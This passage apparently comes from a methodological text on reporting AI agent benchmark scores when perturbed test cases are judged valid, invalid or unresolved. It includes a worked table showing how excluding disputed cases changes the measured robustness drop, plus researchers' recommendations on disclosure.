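- the number of perturbed cases that the researchers generated, rejected and kept for each kind of edit, with the reason for each rejection;
- who or what made those decisions, and whether they had already seen the agents' results;
- the scores with and without the excluded cases, on matched clean and perturbed versions;
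- the number of cases whose validity is still unresolved;
- a comparison of the kept and excluded tasks by difficulty and source;
- success rates for single runs beside any count of tasks with at least one success;
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and how much of them a reference solution or a person used.

The third and fourth items matter most because they show how far the conclusion depends on disputed cases. Suppose a test has 200 pairs of clean and perturbed cases. Reviewers show that 155 perturbed cases are valid and 30 are invalid, but they can't decide about the other 15. An agent passes 160 of the clean cases, or 80% in each of the three groups. It passes 118 of the valid perturbed cases, none of the invalid ones and 3 of the unresolved ones.

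| Pairs counted | Number | Clean success | Perturbed success | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 80.0% | 60.5% | 19.5 |
| Without the invalid cases | 170 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 8.8 |
| Only those shown to be valid | 155 | 80.0% | 76.1% | 3.9 |

A reader who saw only 3.9 or only 19.5 could not infer the other figure. Together, the three rows show that the agent is probably less brittle than the raw score implies, and that resolving 15 cases would remove most of the remaining doubt. The unresolved cases need their own row because they may be the hardest valid ones, which researchers are most likely to have trouble solving.

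Shahriyar and colleagues say that anyone who uses a similarity threshold should publish the share of valid hostile cases it admits. They also recommend reporting separately whether a case is valid, whether the agent saw the changed content, what the agent did, and how reliable the grader is. For tasks that no agent passes, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ask for evidence that the saved solution works, that an empty submission fails, that the agent could reach the tools it needed, and that agents failed at the difficulty the task is meant to test.

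Publishing the stored runs also helps, because readers who disagree with an exclusion can then recalculate the score under their own rule without paying to run the agents again. This only works if the researchers also run the disputed cases and keep the results.
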